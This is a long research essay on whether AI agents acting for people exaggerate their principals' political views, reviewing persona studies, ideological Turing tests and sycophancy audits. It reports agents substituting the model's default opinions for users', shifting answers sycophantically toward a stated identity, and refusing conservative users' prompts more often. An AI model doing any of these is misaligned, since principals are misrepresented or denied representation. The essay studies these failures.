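# Do AI agents caricature the political values of the people they act for?

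## What it means for an agent to caricature the person it serves

AI systems have begun to vote, write and negotiate for people. Such a system is a delegated agent, and the person or group it acts for is its principal. The agent needs some picture of its principal's beliefs to act for them. If the principal is partisan, whether conservative or progressive, that picture can be more partisan than the principal is. The principal would recognise some of their own views in it but would not endorse it. Researchers call this error caricature.

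Suppose a woman saves for retirement through a mutual fund, and an AI agent casts the votes that go with her shares on her behalf. The agent's instructions describe her as a conservative, 52 years old, who works for a trucking firm. A shareholder of an electricity company has proposed that the company publish its carbon emissions every year, and the agent must vote yes or no. She has never mentioned emissions to the agent, so it has only her political label, age and job to go on.

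The case is plausible. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI proxies vote for small investors, whose votes fund managers now cast with little knowledge of what those investors want. Thirty Stanford students built agents for the same job, as their instructor recounts with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew in *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026).

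### What the agent has to go on

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer or act as a described person. A short one might read, "You are a conservative, 52, employed by a trucking firm." The Stanford agents had longer prompts. Each student talked to an agent about how to vote and why, and the class's software saved the answers in a file, which it pasted word for word into the model's instructions before every vote. Nobody retrained the model. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents join debates while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a free-text document about them, and uses it to write opinions on topics the user may never have raised.

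Such a file or document is the agent's working model of its principal, and the language model has to fill in whatever the file lacks. Fulay and colleagues write this as P(y = 1 | x, p), the probability that a shareholder with recorded preferences x would approve proposal p. In the simplest version of their design, every shareholder shares the same language model, so any difference between two shareholders' votes comes from x. Two principals whose x contains only the word "conservative" get the same vote, however else they differ. Fulay and colleagues give the example of an investor who backs climate proposals in general but makes exceptions for the industry she works in, a detail that a label leaves out.

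The wording of the file can exaggerate a person's views before the model acts on it. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas for simulated social media users from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The survey asks people to rate politicians and groups from 0 to 100. In the personas, a rating of 90 or more became "You love" and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". One example is a Californian data analyst who considers herself slightly liberal, but whose persona also says she hates Donald Trump, the NRA and Christian fundamentalists. The survey records where she stands on each of these, though not necessarily how much she cares, and the prompt turns every answer into a standing instruction. Michailidis and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their simulated users were so polarised.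 When they removed a few openly partisan lines, cross-party ties rose towards the levels in real Twitter networks.

### Exaggeration that keeps the subject recognisable

AI researchers use a definition of caricature from an essay about drawing, *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975). Perkins argued that a caricature must exaggerate, and that the features it exaggerates must distinguish its subject from other people, a condition he called individuation. A caricature doesn't have to be funny or ugly. His test for exaggeration compares the subject's true measurement, the measurement in the drawing, and a norm such as the population average. The drawing exaggerates a feature when the true value lies between the norm and the drawn value, so a long nose is drawn longer and a weak chin weaker.

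Perkins also noticed that a caricature is false as a set of measurements but true as an account of tendencies. Nobody has a nose as long as the one drawn, but the person's nose is longer than most. Similarly, an agent that presents the shareholder as a fierce opponent of all environmental rules, when she is mildly sceptical of them, is right about which way she leans but wrong about how far. This makes the error easy to miss. Perkins warned that viewers who accept the part of a caricature they can judge tend to trust the part they cannot, and a principal who sees her agent take roughly her side may well not question the rest.

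*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) extends the definition to language models. Under its version, a simulated person is a caricature to the degree that it exaggerates the persona's distinguishing traits beyond a meaningful response to the topic. Differing from the average answer is not enough, because conservatives do differ from other people on many questions. In the emissions vote, an agent might vote no because a yearly report would cost more than it is worth to investors. That reason concerns the proposal, whether or not the agent is right about the shareholder. If the agent instead votes no because conservatives love free markets and distrust climate activists, its reason concerns conservatives in general. The paper also introduces a measure of caricature, and political personas were among those that scored high on it with GPT-4. It distinguishes caricature from stereotype, which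 is any generalisation about a group, so a text can contain many stereotypes and still score low for caricature.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose a 7-point scale measures views on environmental regulation, where 1 means wanting far more of it, 7 means wanting far less, and the national average is 4.0. All the numbers are invented. The shareholder is at 5.0. Adherents, meaning real people who hold the ideology or identify with the party, average 5.4, and the party's platform corresponds to 6.0. The agent answers 6.5 on her behalf.

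| Compared with | Position | Error if the agent answers 6.5 | Error if the agent answers 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 5.0 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| The average adherent | 5.4 | +1.1 | 0 |
| The party platform | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

At 6.5, the agent exaggerates against every row, since each true value lies between 4.0 and 6.5, but the size of the exaggeration varies a good deal. The shareholder is 1.0 above the national average and the agent puts her 2.5 above it, two and a half times as far out. Against the platform, the ratio is only 1.25. A defender of the agent could choose a group of activists that averages 6.5 and report no error. The people or documents that supply the comparison are the reference group, and a claim that an agent caricatures conservatives means little until its author names one. Perkins similarly thought that the question of whether a drawing is a caricature was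 badly formed until someone specified the scales and norms.

If the agent were at 5.4 instead, it would match the average adherent exactly, and a researcher who compared group averages would find no error. It would still misrepresent the shareholder, because it would present her as the average member of her group, who is 0.4 more conservative than she is. The same agent would make a principal at 5.8 seem less conservative than he is.

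The choice of norm matters as well. Perkins illustrates this with Gulliver, who is enormous in one country and tiny in the next. Compared with her own party instead of the nation, the shareholder stands out as moderate, with a score of 5.0 against an average of 5.4. To caricature her relative to her party, an agent would have to move her down to, say, 4.5 and portray her as a closet liberal. On an issue where her view matches the norm, there is nothing to exaggerate, so an agent that makes her fierce about it is inventing a view.

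### Errors that resemble caricature

An agent that answers 5.4 for every conservative is flattening the group, which means losing the variety that exists among its real members. Ten conservative principals might range from 3.5 to 6.8 and average 5.4, in which case their agents would get the average right but lose the range. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) attributes flattening to training, which rewards the likelier continuation of a text and so works against the less common opinions in a group. In the study, four models from 2023 answered as members of 16 demographic groups, and their answers were less varied than those of real members on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of five answer categories in a hundred tries. Those models are old now, and the study grouped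 people by race, gender, age and disability, not by party.

Wang and colleagues describe a separate fault, in which a model sounds like outsiders imitating a group. This is much closer to caricature. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the pictures of crowds at the border.

An agent can also drift to the model's default view, the answer the model gives when nobody has described a principal. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, recorded such defaults by putting policy proposals to four models without any voter profile, and on contested issues the defaults leaned liberal. For the shareholder, this error is easy to tell from caricature because it moves the agent's answer from her 5.0 towards, say, 3.0. For a liberal at 3.5, an answer of 3.0 could mean that the agent has exaggerated his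 politics or that it has ignored them. Running the same agent for principals on both sides can distinguish the two errors, since caricature moves the agent's answers further apart while drift to the default moves them towards the same point.

Habermolt reports a possible case of this in agents with real users. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users opened with the same phrase, although nearly all of those agents had a substantial document about the person. Low and colleagues say their evidence suggests that the opinions reflected the model's own prior view instead of the user's, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause.

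An agent can also get the direction of a person's views wrong. One Stanford student watched her agent vote against every one of her preferences. Neither Perkins nor Cheng and colleagues would call that a caricature, because a complete distortion keeps nothing of the subject. But in a yes-or-no vote, exaggeration can also lead an agent to vote against the person's preference. Suppose that anyone above 5.8 on the scale would reject the emissions proposal and anyone below would accept it. The shareholder, at 5.0, would vote yes, but her agent, at 6.5, votes no. If the dividing line were 4.5, both would vote no, and the exaggeration would not change her vote. Someone who sees only the ballot therefore can't tell whether the agent got the direction wrong, exaggerated, or made no mistake.

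### Delegate or trustee

So far we have treated the agent's job as matching its principal, but political theorists have disputed for centuries whether a representative should do that. A delegate acts as the principal would, while a trustee acts on its own judgement of the principal's interests. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them this judgement. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents. By the delegate standard, any gap between the agent's answer and the shareholder's 5.0 is an error, however good the agent's reasons. By the trustee standard, the gap alone doesn't show an error, because the agent may have weighed the proposal more carefully than she ever will. A critic has to show that the vote serves her badly. A trustee can still caricature her interests, but asking her how she would have voted is not enough to establish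 that.

The delegate standard is hard to apply to the emissions vote, because the shareholder has no opinion for the agent to copy. Her 5.0 has to stand for what she would answer after reading the proposal, which is how the Stanford class framed its goal. The class found that on many issues its members did not know what they thought, and that the model sometimes seemed to be doing the thinking for them. Fulay, Demir and colleagues go further and hope that agents will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. That would bring the agent close to being a trustee.

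### Why studies of simulated people are indirect evidence

Most research on how models portray partisans involves no principal. Researchers write persona prompts, collect the model's survey answers or posts, and compare them with those of real people who fit the description. The results are relevant to delegated agents because those agents are set up in much the same way. A Stanford agent, for example, was in effect a persona prompt plus a ballot. If a model converts the word "conservative" to a 6.5 in a simulated survey, it probably does the same when the word appears in a principal's file.

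Low and colleagues stress, however, that simulated people cannot see or correct what a model does in their name. A principal may be able to do both, and she can also tell her agent much more than the usual persona contains. Simulation studies could therefore overstate the problem. Some cannot measure accuracy at all. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o invent their voters, so no real person could object to a vote. But being able to correct an agent helps only the people who do it. Of 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one.

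Direct evidence is scarcer. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents interview 746 people in the United States and then speak for them in discussions about dividing an AI safety budget. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. This is encouraging, but the agents had just interviewed their principals on the topic under discussion, which is the opposite of the shareholder's situation. Splitting a safety budget also probably does not divide Americans by party the way abortion or guns do. And participants' preferred allocations shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points over the process, so they may have judged the agent against different opinions from the ones they gave it.

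## The ideological Turing test and its results for people and models

An ideological Turing test checks a portrayal of a political group by showing it to members of that group. Someone states a view they do not hold, and people who hold it judge whether they would accept the statement as their own. Researchers have run such tests on people since the 1970s, and the results give some idea of how much ordinary people exaggerate when they state a view they do not hold. Tests of language models have mostly measured something else. None of this evidence comes from an agent acting for a real person.

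### Caplan's reply to Krugman

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a 2011 post on Econlib, an economics website. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals can describe what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Krugman said that conservatives, when asked what liberals want, answer that liberals want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted that Krugman's claim held among academics. He pointed out that economics students at Princeton had to learn Keynesian arguments but could finish a doctorate without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He agreed, however, that the ability to state an opposing view well is a sign of understanding.

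Caplan wanted to settle the matter with a bet. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. It matters a good deal that the judges in each room hold the view the impostor is faking. One commenter on the post expected a liberal posing as a conservative to find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

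Caplan's post uses two standards of success without separating them. He describes passing as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", which suggests that proponents should like what they read. In his chat-room test, however, the impostor only has to keep proponents from identifying him.

A libertarian law blogger tried the test within days and reported the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers found the imitation of a liberal unconvincing than convincing. The blogger mainly blamed the set-up, since readers knew that a libertarian was writing and were on their guard, but also suspected that the imitation had too little aggressive rhetoric. If so, a more exaggerated liberal might have been more convincing.

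### Hawks and doves

Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran an experiment of this kind in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Caplan quoted Clark McCauley's account of it on Econlib (2013). The researchers asked students who were hawks or doves on the war to write statements that the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that the typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then agreed or disagreed with the statements about their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements their opponents had written than of those their own side had written, mostly because they found the rejected statements too extreme.

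| Judges | Writers of the statements | Rejected as too extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Doves | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Hawks | Hawks | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Doves | Hawks | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Doves | Doves | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Hawks rejected 40% of the statements doves wrote while imitating them, but they also rejected 28% of what other hawks had written. The doves' extra exaggeration therefore comes to 5 statements in 40. For hawks imitating doves, it comes to 1 in 40. McCauley judged the exaggeration to be neither large nor consistent, since only the doves showed a significant amount. Similarly, if conservatives reject a quarter of an agent's statements as too extreme, that means little unless we know how many statements by real conservatives they would reject.

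Dawes and colleagues saw two possible explanations. People may lose track of information that makes an opponent look moderate, because it is harder to take in. Or they may exaggerate an opponent's position because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. The second explanation applies only to rivals, and an agent working for its principal isn't a rival. The first could apply to any writer with a simplified picture of a group, perhaps including a language model, but an experiment on students can't show that.

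Daniel Kuehn, commenting on Caplan's post, suggested another possibility, which again involves the problem of the reference group. The doves might have described the hawks they had in mind quite accurately, but those hawks might have been different people from the students who called themselves hawks.

Impostors can also make the other side sound too moderate. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans gave partisans an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the US health care law. They imitated their opponents poorly, but their imitations were in general less extreme than the genuine arguments. Politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not the other side. Failing an ideological Turing test therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent caricatured its principal's side, because the agent may have made that side sound too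 mild.

### Asking adherents whether they agree

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment on veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit, with 600 writers and 1,200 raters. On veganism, 100 vegans and 100 non-vegans each wrote three reasons a vegan might give for being vegan and three a non-vegan might give for not being one. Ten people from each side then rated each reason from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writer was on. The experiment was meant to measure knowledge of the other side rather than skill in argument, so writers had to give reasons the other person might offer, good or not.

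An impostor's reason passed if its rating was at least as high as the average rating genuine supporters gave their own side's reasons, with that average rounded to the nearest point on the scale. By this relative rule, about 54% passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Brand and colleagues also used an absolute rule, which counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as passes.

| View stated | Impostors | Average rating, genuine | Average rating, impostors | Pass rate, relative rule | Pass rate, absolute rule |
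|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccines | Opponents | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | Supporters | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Against Brexit | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

Vegans appear very bad at imitating non-vegans under the absolute rule but as good as any other group under the relative one, because non-vegans were lukewarm about all the arguments, including their own side's. Their average rating of 4.49 rounds down to 4, the neutral midpoint, so a vegan's imitation passed the relative rule even if the non-vegan who read it neither agreed nor disagreed. Brand and colleagues are right to insist on collecting this baseline, but a pass from an indifferent reader is weak evidence of a good imitation.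 The average ratings are easier to interpret. Impostors scored almost the same as genuine writers on veganism, about a quarter of a point lower on Brexit, and up to three quarters of a point lower on vaccines.

Neither side of any topic did clearly better on the test after Brand and colleagues adjusted for the baseline, so the results support neither Krugman nor Caplan. Writers who said that they often read about the topic or discussed it with people who disagreed did no better than others. Exposure to a debate apparently doesn't guarantee that someone can represent the other side well. That is some reason not to assume that a model can represent a view just because its training data contain a lot about it.

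The pass rates are probably a little too high. Before the rating stage, Brand and colleagues put third-person answers into the first person and removed insults. One writer had called vaccine refusers "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only a plain first-person statement about becoming magnetic. Without this editing, the raters would have known who was an impostor, but it also removed contempt, which is one sign of a caricature.

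The raters also saw one reason at a time. A writer could pass by naming the other side's most popular reason. Brand and colleagues intended this because they wanted to reward familiarity with the reasons people commonly give. An agent that gave the same popular reason for every conservative principal would also do well on such a test, even though it would be ignoring the differences among them.

### Asking adherents to spot the fake

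Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols instead scored their test by whether readers could tell real statements from fake ones. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes the study, which uses data from 2019. The researchers recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a REPUBLICAN because" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because". They randomly assigned half to pretend to belong to the other party, and paid writers a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct guesses.

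In the Experimental History study, readers were about as accurate as chance at telling genuine statements from fakes. The usual measure for such a task is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of genuine statements that readers call real, F is the share of fakes that they call real, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If readers call 70% of both kinds real, d′ is zero. If they call 70% of the genuine statements real but only 50% of the fakes, it is about 0.5. In the study, d′ was close to zero for both parties, even when readers judged statements about their own party. Readers leaned towards calling everything real, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with the party, and the fakes seemed as partisan as the genuine statements, so on average the impostors neither exaggerated nor understated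 the party identity they were imitating.

A caricature could still pass a test of this kind, because a text only has to sound like one of a party's extreme members to escape detection. Suppose that an agent writes, for the conservative shareholder in the emissions vote, that climate reporting is a plot by activists to ruin American industry. Conservative readers have heard people say such things. To use invented numbers, 70% of them guess that a real conservative wrote it, the same share as for genuine statements, so d′ is zero. But when asked how much they agree with it, they give it 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the average statement from their own side. A conservative might say what the agent wrote, but most wouldn't.

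Endorsement is the better rule for catching caricature, but judges who readily agree with their own side may endorse an exaggerated version of its views. The vegans in Brand and colleagues' study rated pro-vegan reasons about 6 out of 7 whether or not a vegan had written them. Dawes and colleagues' judges could object that a statement was too extreme, which tests for exaggeration more directly than a rating of agreement does. The principal isn't a judge under either rule, so most conservatives might endorse a statement that the shareholder herself would refuse to sign.

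### Are short statements too easy?

A reader of the Experimental History post objected that the study wasn't really a Turing test. The reader argued that nobody can tell from the words alone whether "I am a Republican" is true, and that a paragraph is not very different. According to the reader, a proper test needs a conversation in which the judge can ask why the writer thinks something and what they make of the evidence against it. Mastroianni and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that everyone knows which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration, and that writing a hundred words may not require much more knowledge than that.

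The researchers also tested whether computers could detect the fakes. Several methods did no better than the human readers, but a lasso regression, which picks out the most informative features of a text and ignores the rest, got about 70% right. Adding BERT, an early language model, improved on that. So even in a hundred words, impostors left traces that human readers missed. It is less clear what those traces were. They could reflect how people write when they are making things up, rather than how well they understand the other party. One person who took the test online recognized a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote.

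Short texts can still be informative. Brand and colleagues' raters saw single reasons, and on vaccines their ratings of impostors and genuine supporters differed by more than half a point. Part of the problem with the 100-word test may be that it asked readers only whether a statement was real, which leaves out most of what an adherent could report about it.

Nobody knows how a longer test would turn out. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest 1,000 words or live questioning, but they add that genuine partisans might also start to look suspicious under those conditions. The objection is stronger for agents than for people in an experiment, because an agent may write at length for its principal and answer follow-up questions, which is when a person's exceptions to the party line tend to come up. Passing a test with a hundred words of general party sentiment is weak evidence that the agent would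 get those exceptions right.

In May 2024, the researchers in the same study also had GPT-4 judge 48 of the statements, using the instructions that human readers had received. It called even more of the fakes real than people did. It accepted a sarcastic statement from a supposed Democrat in Portland, Oregon, that reads as a parody. GPT-4 is long out of date, and 48 statements is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check a model's judgments against those of adherents before using it in their place.

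### Anthropic's even-handedness scores

*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, recounts that Turing started from a game in which a man poses as a woman, and asked whether a machine in the man's place would fool the interrogator as often. By that standard, a model passes an ideological Turing test if it does as well as a human impostor, and Brand and colleagues' pass rates show roughly how well human impostors do. A principal would presumably want her agent to represent her views better than a political opponent could.

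Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) names the ideological Turing test as an aim. The company wants Claude, its family of models, to be able to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". The evaluation in the same document does not measure whether people on each side recognize or support Claude's descriptions of their views.

The evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. The two prompts in a pair ask for help with the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers together and counts them as even-handed if they show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok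 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These were leading models in 2025, and most of their makers have since released stronger ones.

The grader compares the answers with each other, not with what adherents believe, so a score of 95% is not evidence that a model would pass an ideological Turing test 95% of the time. A model could earn a high score by writing equally cartoonish cases for gun rights and gun control, with the same length and amount of evidence. Supporters of each side might reject the case written for them. Even-handedness is still worth having, and a model that argues well for only one side would probably fail the test on the other.

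Anthropic also checked whether the choice of grader mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models agreed more often, but that could be because they miss the same things. If the human graders had different politics, some of their disagreement may have been what an ideological Turing test is meant to record. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, while Claude marked such pairs down.

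The set-up also limits what the scores mean for agents. Each test was a single answer to a short prompt. The Claude models ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's app, which tell them to follow the company's aims for political topics. Developers building on Claude don't have to use those instructions, so the shareholder's agent might run without them.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant when models discussed contentious topics. But a model's own answers could easily be slanted while its account of Republican views is accurate, or the reverse. To test Anthropic's aim directly, researchers would have Claude write the case for a position and have the position's supporters rate it blind, mixed in with statements from fellow supporters. This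 is Brand and colleagues' design with a model as the impostor. Two experiments did part of this by having people judge what a model wrote in someone else's voice.

### Models in the roles of politicians and partisans

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, took 520 answers that 112 public figures had given on Question Time, a BBC debate programme, and had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate those people answering the same questions. The prompt described each speaker only with the opening paragraph of their Wikipedia article, which typically covers career and party. But the model had probably also seen many of these speakers in its training data, because they were well known. The shareholder's agent would have no such training data about a private investor.

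In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults, who believed all the answers were real, rated the model's as more authentic than the speakers' own. The effect was large (0.55, on a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum) when people saw one answer at a time and weak (0.28) when they saw the two side by side. Raters judged genuine answers less authentic when the researchers attributed them to a random public figure, so they weren't accepting everything. The model had an unfair advantage, because panellists on live television ramble and dodge questions, while GPT-4 Turbo produced 200 tidy words that stuck to the point.

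The model's convincing answers were not always accurate. Raters thought about half of the pairs differed in content, and the authenticity of the model's answer had no notable relation to how closely its content matched the speaker's. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 differing pairs and found 13 in which the model and the speaker took different stances. That is 26% of the sample, or about 13% of all the answers if the stances matched in all the other pairs. So a model can seem more authentic than the real person and still misreport what the person thinks. The researchers did not record whether the model's version was more partisan, so the errors may or may not have been caricatures. The raters were members of the public, and a speaker or a speaker's party colleagues might have been harder to fool.

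*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 playing ordinary partisans, but its data are from late 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to argue for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Most of the 4,955 American participants read messages from GPT-4 or from human consultants and then gave their own views. GPT-4 was about as persuasive when it played a member of the reader's party as when it wrote without a role. The gap was about one percentage point, in favour of the role-play in one comparison and against it in the other, and neither result was statistically significant. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the professional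 political consultants on right-leaning positions, but all of the consultants were Democrats, and they may just have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe, as many people are when they pose as the other side.

Persuasion is a poor guide to faithfulness, since a message can change someone's mind without resembling anything their party would say. It is more relevant that readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the model seldom came across as a member of the intended group. They suggest that it may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to a stereotype that put readers off. Either problem would matter for delegated agents, but the instructions are enough to explain much of the confusion. GPT-4 had to avoid party cues and defend whichever position it received, even one that its assigned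 party usually opposes. About half of the messages in the role-play conditions went against the party line. For example, a reader could sensibly have guessed that a defence of the integrity of US elections came from a Democrat when GPT-4 was playing a Republican.

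## How an agent guesses a person's politics from small cues

People rarely give an agent a full account of their politics. The shareholder's file at least describes her as a conservative. Another person's file might contain only a short biography or a few remarks about "illegal immigrants". The agent has to infer the rest, and a wrong guess leads to errors in its later work.

Most of the evidence comes from research on political sycophancy, which *Poli-Bias* (2026) defines as a shift in a model's analysis towards the user's stated political identity while the facts and the task stay the same. The models in these experiments answered a user or played a role, and none acted on a person's behalf. Only one of the studies asked real users whether the model had understood them.

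### "As a conservative Republican"

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only what the asker said about themselves. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", while others replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The questions came from three standard instruments, which were the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They collected 30,990 responses in total, and could compare those to the panel questions with answers that real Democrats and Republicans gave between 2017 and 2021.

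| What the asker says | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans (range across models) | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column covers the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most, and the last column covers the 30 most divisive. One sentence from a conservative moved all six models from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers. A sentence from a progressive changed the answers much less, because they already resembled Democrats' answers. By the main measure in Törnberg and Schimmel's paper, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. The asymmetry appeared in every model, but I wouldn't rely on the eightfold figure.

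The leftward shift was tiny and averaged about zero over four runs, which makes any ratio meaningless. An agent acting for a liberal principal may therefore answer much as it would with an empty file.

A model's guess about a person's politics may not be neutral even when it has no cues. With no identity stated, the models still predicted that the asker wanted the Democratic answer three times out of four. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits of political bias partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined auditor. But when they had models describe the likely asker, the models mostly described researchers and pollsters, with an average ideology of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the midpoint, so the evidence that models take an unknown asker for a liberal is mixed.

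The share of answers closer to one party can't show whether the models overshot. On the invented 7-point scale, where conservatives average 5.4, answers of 5.4 and 6.5 would both count as closer to conservatives. The distances behind those shares are more informative. Törnberg and Schimmel measured them with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far, to match another. On their scale from 0 to 1, the conservative sentence moved the models' answers 0.148 further from Democrats but only 0.081 closer to Republicans.

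Overshooting would produce a difference like this, because an answer that has gone past the Republicans keeps moving away from Democrats without getting closer to Republicans. Disagreement among Republicans would produce it too. Suppose that 90% of Democrats say yes to a question and 70% of Republicans say no. A model that switches from yes to no moves 0.8 further from Democrats and only 0.4 closer to Republicans, even though it now gives the most common Republican answer. The paper doesn't report the exaggeration coefficient, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. This coefficient expresses how far a predicted group average is pushed from the other group as a multiple of the real gap.

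A model could also take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. If so, their result is more relevant to delegated agents, which are instructed to answer like the people they act for.

### Biographies and loaded words

A stated ideology seems to matter much more than other details about a person. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote 2,700 short biographies that combined ideology, race, gender, age and education, and put them before questions from national election surveys. Ideology was the strongest cue in all eight models that gave enough usable answers. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point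 scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

For someone like the shareholder, the political label would affect the agent's answers far more than her age. Changing a user's age from 40 to 50 moved the average answer by at most 0.03 points, while changing "ideologically neutral" to "conservative" moved it by 0.16 to 0.63. This is reasonable up to a point, since demographic details predict Americans' votes rather poorly. Nobody tested how mentioning an employer in the trucking business would change the answers.

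In six of the eight models, the liberal label moved answers further than the conservative one, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse. The two studies had no models in common, and one used a self-described neutral user as its baseline while the other used no description of the user. It is therefore too early to say that models adapt more to one side.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their questions from surveys that real liberals and conservatives had answered, but they did not compare the models with those people. A gap of 1.48 points could therefore be too wide, too narrow or about right.

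Some models also refused to answer for one side more often than the other. A refusal doesn't caricature the user, but it does fail to represent her. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of prompts from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal users and 11.9% from neutral users.

The same study tested whether word choice alone could act as a cue. One version of a question was about British military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other was about aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". When such terms changed, open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1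 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

These reversals needn't mean that a model has guessed the user's politics. "Regime" implies something about the government, so the two versions are slightly different questions. An agent may also be responding to someone else's words. In the emissions vote, the shareholder who submitted the proposal chose its wording, so an agent that shifts towards the politics of that wording is following the proposer, whatever its principal thinks. Again, the study has no human benchmark, so it can't show whether the same change of words would sway real voters as much.

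### Adapting to a principal or stereotyping her

An agent acting for someone should fit its answers to that person's views, although a chatbot that changed its own opinions to suit the user would be sycophantic. If the shareholder says she is conservative and the agent ignores this, it will probably fall back on the model's default, which is further from her views than a reasonable guess would be.

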